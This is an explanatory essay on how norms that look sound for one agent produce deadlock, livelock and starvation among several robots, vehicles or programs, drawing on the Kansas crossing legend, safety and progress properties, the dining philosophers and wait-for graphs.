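# How sound rules for single agents produce stalls, loops and surprises among several, and how simulation exposes them

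## What norms are and what it means for them to look sound

A norm is a rule about what someone must, may or must not do in given conditions. Engineers write norms for robots, vehicles and software much as legislators write them for drivers. The natural way to check a norm is to imagine a single machine following it, but this misses problems that appear only when several machines follow the same norms in the same place. Each machine can do exactly what its norms require while the group waits forever, repeats the same moves, or produces a result that nobody intended. Computer scientists have known of such failures since the 1960s, from programs that compete for memory and files. Similar failures also occur among road vehicles, software bots and agents built on language models.

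The usual illustration is a railway rule that a standard operating systems textbook, in its chapter *Deadlocks*, presents as a law the Kansas legislature passed early in the 20th century. When two trains approach the same crossing, both must stop completely, and "neither shall start up again until the other has gone." If both crews obey, neither train can leave.

Kansas probably never had such a law. No statute with this wording has turned up, though settling the question would require reading the Kansas session laws, the volumes that print each year's acts. The story also varies. The University of Hawaii's lecture slides *Deadlocks* describe a bill proposed in Kansas, not a law. In *Dumb Railway Laws*, a thread on a railway forum, one contributor places the rule in Washington State and another in Kansas. Legends of America's *Railroad Quips, Quotes & Jokes* calls it a Texas law, as does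 Texas Farm Bureau Insurance's blog, which adds that a state senator added the rule to a bill he wanted to stop.

That blog is an unreliable source. It also lists a Texas law requiring criminals to give their victims 24 hours' notice, but *Myth-busting librarians debunk rumors about Texas' Wild West laws* (Herskovitz, 2014) reports that a lawmaker proposed such a measure in 1973 and it did not pass. In *Wacky Texas Laws* (McPherson, 2014), the same librarians said they could find no record of another law common on such lists, a ban on shooting buffalo from the second floor of a hotel. Neither article deals with trains, but both show that lists of odd laws are weak evidence.

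Both halves of the legendary railway rule resemble real law. *Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co. v. Commonwealth*, an 1896 decision, quoted a Kentucky statute that required trains to stop fully at least fifty feet before the point where two railroads cross, unless safety equipment already protected the crossing. In the Kansas case *Chicago, Kansas & Western Railroad v. Ransom*, also from 1896, trains of two companies were heading for the same crossing. The court accepted that a jury could fault one engineer for starting toward it when he saw the other train moving, instead of waiting. It is sensible to stop before a crossing and to wait for a train in motion. But the legendary rule leaves out the words "in motion", so a stationary train has to wait for another stationary train.

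### The vocabulary

An agent is a program, robot or vehicle that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. A driverless taxi is an agent, but a traffic light on a fixed timer is not, because it observes nothing.

Researchers have no single definition of a norm. *Simulation and NorMAS*, a survey by Balke, Cranefield and colleagues of work that simulates norms in groups of agents, treats norms as regularities of behaviour that guide agents' decisions in a social environment. On this view, agents expect one another to conform, and deviation usually brings some kind of punishment. The survey covers conventions, social norms and legal norms, with no firm borders between them, since a convention can become an explicit prescription and eventually a law. It also reports the social theorist Jon Elster's definition of a social norm as an injunction to act or to abstain from acting, which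 is closer to what an engineer writes down.

For machines, the source of a norm matters a great deal. A designer can build it into every agent, as researchers have done in simulations that fixed each driver's tendency to keep to the left or the right. These agents can't disobey, so punishment is unnecessary. Expectations still matter, because keeping to the right is only useful if the oncoming driver does the same.

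Norms come as obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and a single provision of traffic law can contain all three. Under the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Obedience to signal indicating approach of train or other on-track equipment*, a driver who meets a lowered gate or a warning signal at a railroad crossing "shall stop" between 15 and 50 feet from the nearest rail, which is an obligation, and "shall not proceed" until it is safe, which is a prohibition. Once it is safe, the prohibition ends and the driver has permission to go on, but the provision does not oblige the driver to do so.

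An agent complies with its norms if it does what they require and avoids what they prohibit whenever their conditions hold. When the gate is down at a railroad crossing, a driver who stops thirty feet from the rail complies, but one who stops at ten feet does not. A driver who never goes near a railroad also complies, though trivially. An observer can check each driver's compliance separately, without knowing whether the other drivers reached their destinations.

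The joint state is the situation of all agents and their environment at one moment. At a four-way stop, it includes each car's position, speed and turn signals. A driver sees only some of this, and the norms that apply to that driver usually refer to even less.

Suppose a passage is two lanes wide and five cells long, and each cell has room for one robot. A robot alone in the passage can be in any of 10 places. Two robots that never share a cell can be in 10 × 9 = 90 joint states. Testing the norms with one robot covers the 10 single-robot states but none of the 90 joint states.

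A trace is the recorded sequence of states, observations, applied norms and actions in one run. For a driverless car at the Kansas crossing, it might begin with the car 200 feet from the rail, its camera detecting a lowered gate, the obligation to stop taking effect, and the car braking. Later entries would show the gate rising, the prohibition ending and the car moving off. A dashboard video would be a poorer record because it would show the car stopping but not which norm the car was applying, which an investigator wants to know when two norms could each explain the stop.

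### How a norm passes on paper

People who review a norm before any machine runs it can ask whether it reads sensibly, whether it contradicts another norm, and whether it works for one agent in the cases its author had in mind. A norm that fails any of these checks needs rewriting, but one that passes them all can still have many faults.

Reading a norm for sense means imagining oneself as the agent and asking whether the purpose is clear and whether one could comply. To a train engineer, "stop before the crossing and let the other train go" is easy to follow and has an obvious point. The absurdity appears only when the reader pictures the engineers of both trains following it at once, and most norms do not make the second agent so obvious. The Kansas provision on railroad crossings, for instance, places a duty on the driver of the car but none on the train, so it can be judged from the driver's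 position alone.

Two norms contradict each other when one obliges an agent to do what the other prohibits in the same conditions. Reviewers can look for such conflicts by reading the norms, or write them in a formal policy language and have a program search for conflicts. But whether norms conflict may depend on which joint states actually arise. Kansas passed a law on standing trains in 1897 and changed it in 1903. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Permitting trains, engines or cars to stand on public highway* prohibits a railroad company from letting a train stand across a street for more than ten minutes without leaving an opening at least thirty feet wide (a 2018 ruling held that federal law preempts it).

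Suppose that the legendary crossing rule had applied alongside this one. One rule covers trains that meet at a crossing and the other covers blocked streets, and a train can satisfy both by stopping, letting another pass and leaving within ten minutes. But if two trains meet and each is long enough to block a street behind it, both crews must open a gap after ten minutes. That requires moving part of the train, which the crossing rule prohibits until the other train has gone. A reviewer who considered one train at a time would have missed this conflict, because it arises only when two trains meet.

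In the cases its author imagined, a norm can be locally correct, which means it gives the intended result for one agent when nothing around that agent reacts to it. The railway rule is locally correct because a train that arrives while another is already rolling through the crossing stops, waits for the other to clear the line, and goes on. Repeated tests of that case, with trains of any length, would reveal no flaw.

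An English railway accident shows how rules can fail in cases their designers did not imagine. At the Clayton Tunnel, near Brighton, the signalmen at each end could telegraph three messages: that a train had entered, that the tunnel was clear, and a question asking whether the train had left. The scheme assumed that only one train would be in the tunnel at a time. In August 1861 the entrance signal failed to return to danger, and a second train followed the first inside. The signalman there asked his colleague whether the tunnel was clear. The colleague had seen a train come out, so he replied that it was. A third train then entered and hit the second, whose driver had seen a red flag, stopped, and begun to back out. The reply was accurate for the one train the colleague knew about, but the codes had no message for two trains in the tunnel.

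### Safety and progress

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement that help explain the accident at Clayton and the standoff at the crossing. A safety property requires that something bad, such as the collision in the Clayton tunnel, never happens. A progress property, which computer scientists call liveness, requires that something good, such as arrival, eventually happens. The standoff violates this second kind of requirement.

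Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction precise in 1985. In their framework, a run is an endless sequence of joint states, and a property is the set of runs that satisfy a requirement.

- With a safety property, every run that violates it does so at some definite point. After that point no continuation can repair the run. Once two robots have collided, nothing they do later makes the run free of collisions.
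- With a progress property, every finite stretch of a run has some continuation that satisfies the requirement. Two robots that have stood still for an hour may yet both arrive.

They also proved that every property of runs combines a safety property and a progress property. A designer who lists only what must not happen has therefore usually left the progress property out of the specification.

A recording can prove that a safety property failed, but a recording that stops before the good event can't prove that a progress property failed, because the event might have happened later. Adding a deadline solves this problem by turning the requirement into a safety property. For example, if the robot must arrive within sixty seconds, a run that reaches the sixty-first second without an arrival has permanently failed. The Kansas limit of ten minutes for standing trains has the same form.

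Suppose the robots in the passage have one norm, which is never to enter an occupied cell. If they start in different cells and move one at a time, every move ends in a cell that was empty. The robots are therefore still in different cells after each move, so they never share one. This proves that the norm guarantees the safety property for any number of robots. If robots can move at the same instant, two could step into the same empty cell, so the norm must also count a cell as occupied once another robot is about to enter it.

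The norm does not ensure progress. Two robots that never move comply with it perfectly, because they never enter an occupied cell. Standing still satisfies any set of norms that only prohibit movement. A driver who stops thirty feet from the rail and stays there for a week has not broken the Kansas provision, though other traffic laws may forbid it. An engineer who wants the agents to reach their destinations has to add something that makes them move, and then check that they still arrive when they meet one another on the way.

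Progress can fail in several ways, and computer scientists have separate names for them.

- **Deadlock** is a state in which each agent of a group waits for another of the group, so none can proceed. In NYU's *Operating Systems* (2007), a set of lecture notes, the road example is gridlock, with the cars as the waiting parties and the spaces they occupy as the things they wait for.
- **Livelock** is a run in which agents keep acting and reacting to each other but none gets nearer its goal.
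- **Starvation** is a run in which the group advances but one agent is passed over without end. Siena College's *Topic Notes* (2020) give the example of a one-lane tunnel that keeps admitting cars from one direction, while those at the other end wait.

Starvation shows why the wording of a progress property matters. At the Siena tunnel, some car always gets through eventually, but not every car does. A traffic engineer who measured only the number of cars per hour might conclude that the tunnel works well.

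These failures can occur without a malicious agent or a broken rule. At the legendary crossing, both crews want to leave, both know the rule and both follow it, so the trains can move again only if one crew breaks it. Stricter enforcement would make matters worse. Balke and colleagues describe enforcement as discouraging violators with sanctions or encouraging compliers with benefits, and either would give the crews another reason to stay put.

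## Why a rule that works for one agent can fail for two

Suppose the two-lane passage runs north to south, with a west lane, an east lane, and rows numbered 1 to 5 from the southern end. Robot A enters from the south and drives north, while robot B enters from the north and drives south. Each moves one cell per step and goes straight ahead whenever the cell in front is free. Its sensors cover only two cells, the one in front and the one beside it in the other lane. Both robots follow the earlier norm about occupied cells and a second one that gets them past obstacles:

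- Norm 1: never enter an occupied cell.
- Norm 2: if your lane is blocked, step sideways into the other lane.

An engineer testing these norms with one robot might park a crate in row 3 of the west lane and send A up that lane. When A reaches row 2, Norm 1 stops it from going on, and Norm 2 moves it into the east lane, which is clear to the northern end. One sidestep is enough for a crate in any row ahead of the robot, so Norm 2 is locally correct.

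Suppose B replaces the crate, so that A, in row 2 of the west lane, faces B in row 3. Each detects a blocked lane and a free cell beside it, so both step sideways at the same time. This complies with Norm 1, because they enter different cells and both cells were empty, but it leaves them face to face in the east lane. The next step takes both back to the west lane and restores the joint state they started from. Nothing in the norms depends on chance or on how much time has passed, so the robots repeat these two steps forever, a failure called livelock.

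Suppose the engineer replaces Norm 2 with "if your lane is blocked, wait until it is clear." This norm would leave a robot stuck behind a crate, but it works for people and trolleys, which move off by themselves. When A and B meet, each waits for the other to leave and neither moves, so the livelock becomes a deadlock.

People sometimes end such a standoff by walking around the robot, but two robots that both wait have no person to do this. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video analysis of robots in transit spaces, describes an airport cleaning robot that stopped in the path of two groups of passengers. Had it kept going, it would probably have been out of their way by the time they arrived. The passengers stopped too, and for a few seconds nobody moved. Then one group walked around the robot to the left and the other to the right.

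If A follows the sidestepping norm and B follows the waiting norm, A moves into the east lane, B finds its own lane clear, and they pass. If both follow the same norm, whichever it is, they fail to pass.

### Why identical robots stay in step

The livelock follows from four conditions, none of which is peculiar to sidestepping:

- Both robots run the same deterministic program, so the same observations and the same memory always lead to the same action.
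- The program treats left and right alike. Norm 2 mentions only "the other lane", which is on A's right and on B's left.
- Each robot's observations mirror the other's.
- The robots move simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other's move before making its own.

A and B start in mirror-image positions on either side of the line between rows 2 and 3. Under the four conditions they make mirror-image moves, so after one step their positions are still mirror images and their memories still match. The same reasoning applies to every later step. Mirror-image positions are always in the same lane, and the robots can only pass each other in different lanes, so they never pass.

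Extra instructions don't help while the conditions hold. A designer might add a counter that makes each robot stand still for one step after three failed sidesteps. Both counters would reach three at the same time, so the robots would pause together and then start again together.

Computer scientists use the same argument for networks. *Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, considers a ring of identical computers that must choose one of themselves as leader. The computers start in the same state, send and receive the same messages, and do the same computation, so they finish every round in the same state. A leader would have to be in a different state from the rest, so no deterministic program can elect one. Dana Angluin published the first impossibility results of this kind in 1980, for a wide class of symmetric networks.

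Dropping just one condition can free the robots. If they move in turn and A goes first, A steps into the east lane, and B drives on through the cell A has left. A program that distinguishes left from right also works. For example, the norm "when blocked, move to the lane on your right, and if you are already there, wait" sends A to the east lane and keeps B in the west lane, which is on B's right.

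Two robots that follow the waiting norm stay stuck even if they take turns moving, because whichever robot's turn it is, the other is still in front of it.

### The dining philosophers

The best-known result about symmetry and waiting concerns a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Philosophers sit around a circular table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher thinks until hungry, then needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. Philosophers can pick up only one chopstick at a time and can't take one from a neighbour's hand. After eating, they put both down and go back to thinking. The chopsticks represent anything that programs must share but can't use at the same time, such as a file or a printer.

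An obvious rule is to pick up the left chopstick, wait for the right one, eat, and put both down. It never fails for a philosopher whose neighbours are thinking. But if everyone gets hungry at once and picks up the left chopstick, no chopsticks are left, and everyone waits for a neighbour to put one down.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no rule can avoid this under certain constraints. The philosophers must be identical and start in the same state, and the chopsticks must also start in identical states. There can be no central memory or coordinator, so a philosopher can affect others only through the chopsticks shared with neighbours. The program must be deterministic. No such program can guarantee that even one hungry philosopher will eventually eat, let alone all of them.

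In the proof, the philosophers act one at a time, in order around the table, and each takes one small action per round. If they all start a round in matching states, they all choose the same action, such as reaching for the left chopstick. Each reaches for a different chopstick, so nobody's result depends on what the others did earlier in the round, and their states match again at the end. If one philosopher picked up a second chopstick, all of them would have to hold two by the end of that round. That is impossible because there are only as many chopsticks as philosophers, so no philosopher ever gets the two needed to eat.

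Taking turns breaks the symmetry between agents only when the second learns about the first's move in time to use it. This is why it frees two sidestepping robots but not the dining philosophers. When robot A sidesteps first, it changes what robot B detects before B moves, but a philosopher's turn changes nothing that matters to the next philosopher's choice.

The theorem shows that every program of this kind has some order of turns in which nobody eats, so no such program can guarantee that someone will eat, although not every run need get stuck. Herescu and Palamidessi's *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* lists four deterministic solutions, each of which relaxes one of the theorem's constraints. Two give up symmetry, either by numbering the chopsticks and having everyone reach for the higher-numbered one first, or by dividing the philosophers into two colours that reach first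 to opposite sides. The other two use a central monitor, or require a ticket before reaching and hand out one fewer ticket than there are philosophers, so the philosophers no longer manage by themselves. Lehmann and Rabin's own solution is to let each philosopher choose a side at random.

In *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues (2019) simulate driverless cars under the Japanese rule of giving way to the left. When a car arrives on each of the four roads, every car has another on its left, and all four may wait. They write that deterministic choices alone cannot avoid this, so they let a waiting car start at random. But cars are not identical, and if each could read the others' licence plates, a rule that the lowest number goes first would settle the order without randomness. The symmetry argument is therefore most worrying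 for large fleets of identical machines running identical software. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) also gives symmetry as the source of the difficulty when language-model agents play the dining philosophers.

### Assumptions about the other agent

Agents can also block each other without any symmetry, because each norm works only if the other agent behaves in a certain way. The sidestepping norm works if the obstacle stays where it is, as a crate does, but another sidestepping robot will move. The waiting norm works if the obstacle will leave, as a trolley does, but two waiting robots would each leave only after the other had left, so neither moves.

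The problem can also arise without symmetry, when robots come from different makers. Suppose a hospital owns two fleets, and every robot broadcasts how urgent its load is, with no two loads equally urgent. Under the first maker's norm, the robot with the more urgent load goes first, while under the second maker's norm, the northbound robot does. In both fleets, the robot that goes first moves into the other lane and drives on while the other waits. Each norm settles every head-on meeting within its own fleet, because one load is always more urgent and one robot is always northbound.

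Now let A come from the first maker and B from the second, and let them meet head-on in one lane.

| A is heading | More urgent load | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | A's | goes | waits | they pass |
| north | B's | waits | waits | deadlock |
| south | A's | goes | goes | livelock, if they move at once |
| south | B's | waits | goes | they pass |

The robots run different programs, carry different loads and base their decisions on different facts, but two of the four cases still fail. Each maker could truthfully report that its own robots had never blocked each other in testing.

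Something similar seems to have happened at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Knight (2021) reported in *Wired* that delivery robots there used to end up in standoffs in hallways or outside lifts "several times a day", according to Selina Seah, who directs a centre at the hospital. He presents this as an example of the wider difficulty robots from different makers have in sharing busy spaces. The count is Seah's estimate, and we can't tell from a standoff alone which rules produced it. But the hospital's document on connecting robots to its shared control software requires an arbitration layer to avoid conflicts between different vendors' machines and resolve any that still arise.

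According to the trade article *Enhancing AMR Coordination Across Multiple Vendors*, robots from different vendors also get stuck when they share a lift, because when it arrives each waits for the others to get out. Facilities therefore set aside a separate lift for each vendor's robots. Brian Gerkey, then chief executive of Open Robotics, described a Singapore customer whose hospital had robots from three vendors and could not add a fourth because it had run out of lifts. Gerkey had an interest in the story, since Open Robotics promotes its own *ROMI-H*, software that lets different vendors' robots work together, but a rule such as "let the others out first" would produce this behaviour.

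Assumptions about people can be just as wrong. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes service robots in a university building that had trouble passing people in the hallways, like two people who block each other by stepping to the same side. The researchers fitted the robots with turn signals to show which way they would go, but the signals did not help because the study's participants did not understand them.

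Mismatched assumptions can also lead to a crash. *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (Johnson, 2019) uses the name "reciprocal dance" for agents that keep making emergency manoeuvres because their models of how the other will behave are incompatible. The two agents in its simulation are in the same car and have no symmetry between them. A driver holds the throttle fully open toward a stationary cyclist, as someone asleep at the wheel might, while a safety system tries to brake. The driver's command ignores the cyclist, and the safety system brakes only when it calculates that it must, so the car repeatedly speeds up and slows down as it gets close. The system assumes the brakes are weaker than they really are, which should make it cautious, but without further measures the car still hits the cyclist.

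A small example from computer science shows when circular assumptions are dangerous. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes two processes and two variables, c and d, which both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d.

Suppose two variables, c and d, must always equal 0. The first process keeps c at 0 as long as d stays at 0, and the second keeps d at 0 as long as c stays at 0. Each guarantee depends on the other, but both hold in the combined system. For either to fail, one process would have to change its variable first, while the other variable was still 0, and its guarantee rules that out.

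Another requirement is that both variables eventually equal 1. The first process will set c to 1 if d ever becomes 1, and the second will set d to 1 if c ever becomes 1. Each process satisfies its rule, but both variables stay at 0 forever. This time there is no first moment at which either fails.

The two requirements are a safety property and a progress property, and the same difference appears in the passage. When each agent's promise depends on the other's, they can safely rely on "A stays out of B's cell as long as B has stayed out of A's", but not on "A will move once B has moved". Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note that mutual dependence between assumptions and guarantees is a known source of faulty proofs.

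We can repair a circular progress argument by ordering its dependencies in time. *The circular compositional proof*, a tutorial on verifying processor designs, considers instructions that wait for one another's results. To prove that an instruction's inputs arrive by time t, it assumes only that results arrive up to time t − 1. Each instruction then depends on something earlier, and the chain has a beginning. Two robots waiting for each other have no earlier move to depend on, so the argument has no starting point.

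### Whether the norm was merely incomplete

When every robot in the building runs the same program, it is fair to criticize Norm 2 as unfinished and say that a more careful author would have added a clause for obstacles that react. This is because the designer knows what the other robots will do and can test the program against itself, a test the keep-right norm would pass.

But suppose B comes from a maker whose robots keep left. A and B meet in the west lane as before. A moves to its right and B moves to its left, which puts both in the east lane. They are face to face again, and each is in the lane its own norm prescribes, so both wait, although either norm would have let them pass if both had followed it.

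No extra clause can make a deterministic norm work with every partner. Anyone who knows A's program can predict its next move and write a program for B that always mirrors that move. Two such robots never pass, for the reason given earlier. That partner is contrived, but the keep-left robot does much the same thing, even though nobody designed it to block A. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a norm is complete only after specifying which partners it has to work with.

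A designer can specify an agent's partners by stating an assumption about them instead of listing them. Abadi and Lamport point out that a designer who does not know where a component will be used must state what the component assumes about its environment, and guarantee its behaviour only while that assumption holds. "Every oncoming robot keeps right" is an assumption that covers any number of robots, including ones not yet built. Once it is written down, a reviewer can judge the norm by itself. Someone still has to check that the assumption is true of the robots in a particular building, and check again when new ones arrive.

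### How much real-world irregularity helps

Another objection is that real agents are never perfectly symmetrical. Clocks drift, wheels slip, and two robots rarely reach the same spot at exactly the same moment. These small differences might break up any cycle of matching moves before it matters.

*A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) describes simulations of pairs of pedestrians walking toward each other on a pavement 2.5 metres wide. Each pedestrian plans a path, keeps updating an estimate of where the other will go, and replans when the risk of a collision seems too high. Their perception is noisy and takes about half a second to register a change. Siebinga ran each of five scenarios 100 times and counted the runs in which both pedestrians changed sides repeatedly, defined as at least two changes of plan each.

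| Pedestrians | Runs with repeated side changes | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, both in the middle | 6 | 2 |
| Each starting 0.1 m off centre, on different sides | 0 | 0 |
| One more cautious than the other | 0 | 0 |
| Both expecting to be passed on the same hand | 3 | 0 |
| Expecting to be passed on opposite hands | 26 | 25 |

With noise alone, the identical pedestrians avoided the problem in 94 of 100 runs, and with an offset the width of a hand they avoided it every time. This supports the objection, but six failures in a hundred would still be a nuisance in a building where robots meet head-on all day.

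The last row is harder to reconcile with the objection, because these pedestrians differ from each other but do far worse than identical ones. A difference between agents helps only if it leads them to do different things, and here it doesn't. The pedestrians face each other, so one person's left and the other's right are the same side of the pavement. Each expects the other to take that side, so both move to the opposite one.

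Siebinga could not check the model against recordings of the real dance, because existing studies of pedestrians report none, and one researcher who tried to reproduce the dance in a laboratory failed. Like most robots, the simulated pedestrians can't speak or wave each other through, so they probably collide more often than real pedestrians do.

One agent can adjust to another's move only if the gap between their decisions is longer than the time it takes for the first move to become recognisable. Suppose two robots each commit to a move 20 milliseconds after detecting each other, give or take 5 milliseconds, but a sidestep takes half a second to become recognisable. Both will commit long before either can tell what the other is doing, so the small variation in their timing doesn't help. If each paused for a random time of up to several seconds, one would usually see the other's move before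 committing to its own. Faster decisions can therefore make the robots more likely to keep stepping into each other's way, unless they also get faster at recognising each other's moves.

Differences in speed must also be large to guarantee that two robots heading for the same point avoid a deadlock. A difference of a few per cent, such as uneven wheels might cause, is far too small. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) treats the robots' speeds as equal if they differ by no more than a small margin. If each robot has length l and is at distance d from the point, one must travel d + l before the other has travelled d to get completely clear. If they begin at nearly the same speed, the first must therefore speed up by a factor of about 1 + l/d. At a distance of one robot length, that means going twice as fast. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) requires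 a factor of at least two to guarantee that such robots get through without a deadlock.

The norms also have to take an asymmetry into account for it to help. The meeting in the passage was asymmetrical because A, in row 2, had one row behind it, while B, in row 3, had two. A norm requiring the robot nearer its own entrance to back out would have freed them both. Norm 2 does not mention this difference, and the sensors do not detect it, so it has no effect.

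Irregular timing does not prevent deadlock under the waiting norm. If A arrives ten seconds before B, A drives on until B is in front of it, and then both wait. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses a comparable problem in robots whose controllers steer them toward their goals while keeping them from colliding. It describes deadlock as a balance of forces that stalls the robots before they arrive, and it identifies starting positions, goals and controller settings that always lead to it. The stall keeps the robots safe and occurs when they are on the verge of violating the safety requirement.

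Finally, agents that start out of step can become synchronised. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, studied routers, the machines that direct internet traffic and send each other updates at regular intervals. Each router has its own timer, which should keep the messages spread out. But if an update arrives while a router is preparing its own, the router handles both before resetting its timer. Two routers whose messages overlap can therefore reset their timers together and send together from then on, and others join them in the same way. The shift to synchronised traffic is abrupt, and adding a single router can be enough to cause it.

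Lecture slides from the University of Michigan describe a simulation in which 20 routers started at different times, formed clusters that sometimes broke up, and eventually all synchronised. Adding a random amount of about 1.4 times a router's message-processing time to each timer prevented this. Separating routers that had already synchronised required a random amount of about 2.8 times the processing time.

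## Deadlock, when agents wait for each other

When robots A and B follow the waiting norm and meet head-on in one lane, each waits for the other and neither can proceed. *System Deadlocks*, a 1971 survey by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, gives the usual account of this state, in computers that run several programs at once. In their example, one program controls the only channel to a disk and waits for a second program to finish updating a file. The second program can't finish because it needs the disk. Neither program needs more than the computer has, and either could finish if it ran alone.

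A deadlock like this arises only if four conditions hold at once:

- Mutual exclusion: each agent needs sole use of a resource.
- Hold and wait: agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from an agent that is still using it.
- Circular wait: the agents form a closed chain, in which each holds something that the next one wants.

In the passage, the resources are cells. Norm 1 allows only one robot per cell, a robot stays in its cell until the next one is free, and nobody lifts robots out of the way. These conditions also hold when A drives through alone, but then they do no harm. Circular wait requires at least two robots, as when A needs B's cell and B needs A's. A test with one robot therefore can't reveal a deadlock, however often the engineer repeats it.

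### Doomed before they stop

A deadlock can become unavoidable while all the agents are still working. Coffman and colleagues show this with a diagram they credit to Dijkstra. The horizontal axis shows one program's progress and the vertical axis shows the other's, so a run of the two programs is a line that only goes right or up. The line can't enter any area where both programs would be using the same resource. In a region next to these areas, each program holds one resource and will soon request the one the other holds. A line that enters this region can't leave it, although both programs may keep working normally for a while.

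In the passage, robots that follow the waiting norm never change lanes, so they are bound to get stuck if they are in the same lane and A is still south of B. This is true of 20 of the 90 joint states, because each lane has ten such pairs of rows. In eight of the 20, the robots are already face to face. In the other 12, at least one empty cell separates them and at least one robot can still move. But neither robot's sensors detect the other until they are face to face, and an alarm that went off when both robots stopped would also be too late to prevent the deadlock.

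### The wait-for graph

We can find a deadlock by drawing a wait-for graph, which has a dot for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for. For the two robots, the arrows from A to B and from B to A form a cycle.

If each waiting agent waits for one specific other, there is a deadlock exactly when the graph has a cycle. No agent on a cycle can move first, because each needs the next one to move before it does. Conversely, if every agent in a group is waiting for another in the group, you can follow the arrows from one to the next without reaching an end. The group is finite, so you must eventually return to an agent you have already passed, which completes a cycle.

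An agent can be stuck without being on the cycle. If robot C drives up behind A, the graph gains an arrow from C to A, but nobody is waiting for C. Removing C would leave A and B deadlocked, while removing B would free both A and C. Removing A would only bring B and C face to face, creating a new cycle.

A cycle does not always mean deadlock when any of several identical things would satisfy an agent. Imagine a workshop with four jacks, all in use. Robot P has two and needs one more, robot Q has one and needs two more, and robot R has one and needs no more. P and Q each want jacks that the other is holding, which makes a cycle. But R will finish and put its jack down. P can then pick it up, finish, and release all three of its jacks, and Q can take the two it needs.

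Coffman and colleagues give a procedure for such cases. The steps are to find an agent whose remaining needs the free resources can meet, assume that it finishes and returns everything it holds, and repeat until no such agent remains. Any agents left are in deadlock. If R needed one more jack too, the first search would find no such agent, and all three robots would be in deadlock.

### Four cars at a crossing

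Many countries that drive on the right have the same basic rule for crossings without signs or lights, which is to give way to the car on your right. A car arriving from the south has the east road on its right, a car from the east has the north road on its right, and so on around the crossing. If every car wants to go straight ahead, the wait-for graphs look like this, with an arrow meaning "waits for":

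| Cars arriving from | Wait-for graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| south | no arrows | it goes |
| south and east | south → east | east goes, then south |
| south and north | no arrows | both go |
| south, east and north | south → east → north | north goes, then east, then south |
| all four roads | south → east → north → west → south | nobody goes |

There are 14 ways to put a car on one, two or three of the four roads. In each, at least one car has an empty road on its right and can start. The rule fails only when there is a car on every road, so an engineer who tested it with one, two or three cars would have seen it work every time.

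The three-car case also has a weakness, which is starvation rather than deadlock. If cars keep arriving from the north without a break, the cars from the east and south never get a turn. The graph never contains a cycle, because the arrow from the east car always leads to a car that is about to go.

In the four-car deadlock, the middle of the crossing is empty, so any one driver could break the rule and get across if the other three stayed where they were. The traffic jam that Coffman and colleagues use as an illustration is harder to escape. Cars fill the sides of a square, all going the same way round, and none can move until the car in front does. Breaking a rule would not help these drivers, because there is no free space to move into.

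Traffic codes do little for the four-car case. Section 8 of Germany's code gives priority to whoever comes from the right, with exceptions for signs and for vehicles coming off field or forest tracks, but none for a crossing with a car at every approach. Section 11 adds that drivers must give up their priority when the traffic situation requires it, and that others may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with the driver who gives way. People can settle the matter with a wave, but the rule doesn't determine who should wave, because each of the four drivers has priority over one of the others and so has the same duty to give it up. A driverless car would also need some way to reach the understanding.

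At a four-way stop in the United States, drivers usually let the first car to arrive go first, and yield to the car on their right only when they arrive together. State laws on simultaneous arrivals are commonly written for two vehicles, so four drivers who arrive together have to use their own judgment. Going by order of arrival prevents a cycle, since some car must have come first, but only if the drivers agree which one it was.

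### Deadlocks from errors and long roads

*A-DRIVE* (Aoki and Rajkumar, 2022) describes two self-driving cars that reach a crossing at nearly the same time, where errors in their clocks or position estimates lead each to conclude that the other has priority. Even a small error can cause this. If one car arrives a tenth of a second before the other but its clock is two tenths of a second ahead, it will record a later arrival time than the one the other car reports. If the other car goes by what it saw, it also concludes that it came second, and both cars wait.

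A-DRIVE, by Aoki and Rajkumar, is a method for getting cars out of deadlocks by having them negotiate or use waiting times to decide which of them backs up. Its classification traces deadlocks at crossings and on other shared stretches of road to two causes.

One is system failure, meaning an error in control, communication, position or timing. Besides the disagreement over arrival, their examples include a car that overshoots the stop line and waits for oncoming traffic, which can't pass because the car is in the way. Where the road has no painted line, each car has to work out its own virtual one. That line may leave enough room for an oncoming car but not for a truck, and then the waiting car has to recalculate and back up.

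The other cause is the length of the shared road. On a long single-track lane, two cars can enter from opposite ends before either can detect the other by sensor or contact it by radio. When they meet, one has to back up to a passing place. This can happen even if every component works perfectly. The 12 states of the robots' passage in which the robots can still move but can't avoid deadlock are the same problem on a small scale.

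The classification leaves out deadlocks that the priority rule itself creates. When four cars at an ordinary crossing all give way to the right, they deadlock even though no system has failed and they could all see one another from the start. Aoki and Rajkumar assume a coordination protocol such as first come, first served, which determines which of any two cars goes first as long as the data are correct. Two causes may be enough for cars that use such a protocol, but we need a third for a rule that can produce a cycle from correct data.

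### Standstills that are not deadlocks

A group of agents can be stationary without being in deadlock. If a car's motor fails in a narrow street, the cars behind it wait, but the broken car isn't waiting for any of them. If we draw an arrow from each waiting car to the one it is waiting for, the arrows lead to the broken car and end there. Towing that car away frees the others.

The distinction affects how engineers write protocols. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019) describes a system in which a car asks the cars with priority over it for permission to cross. In an earlier version, permission expired after a set time, so no car could wait forever. But if a car stopped halfway across, another car could get permission to cross once that time ran out, and hit it.

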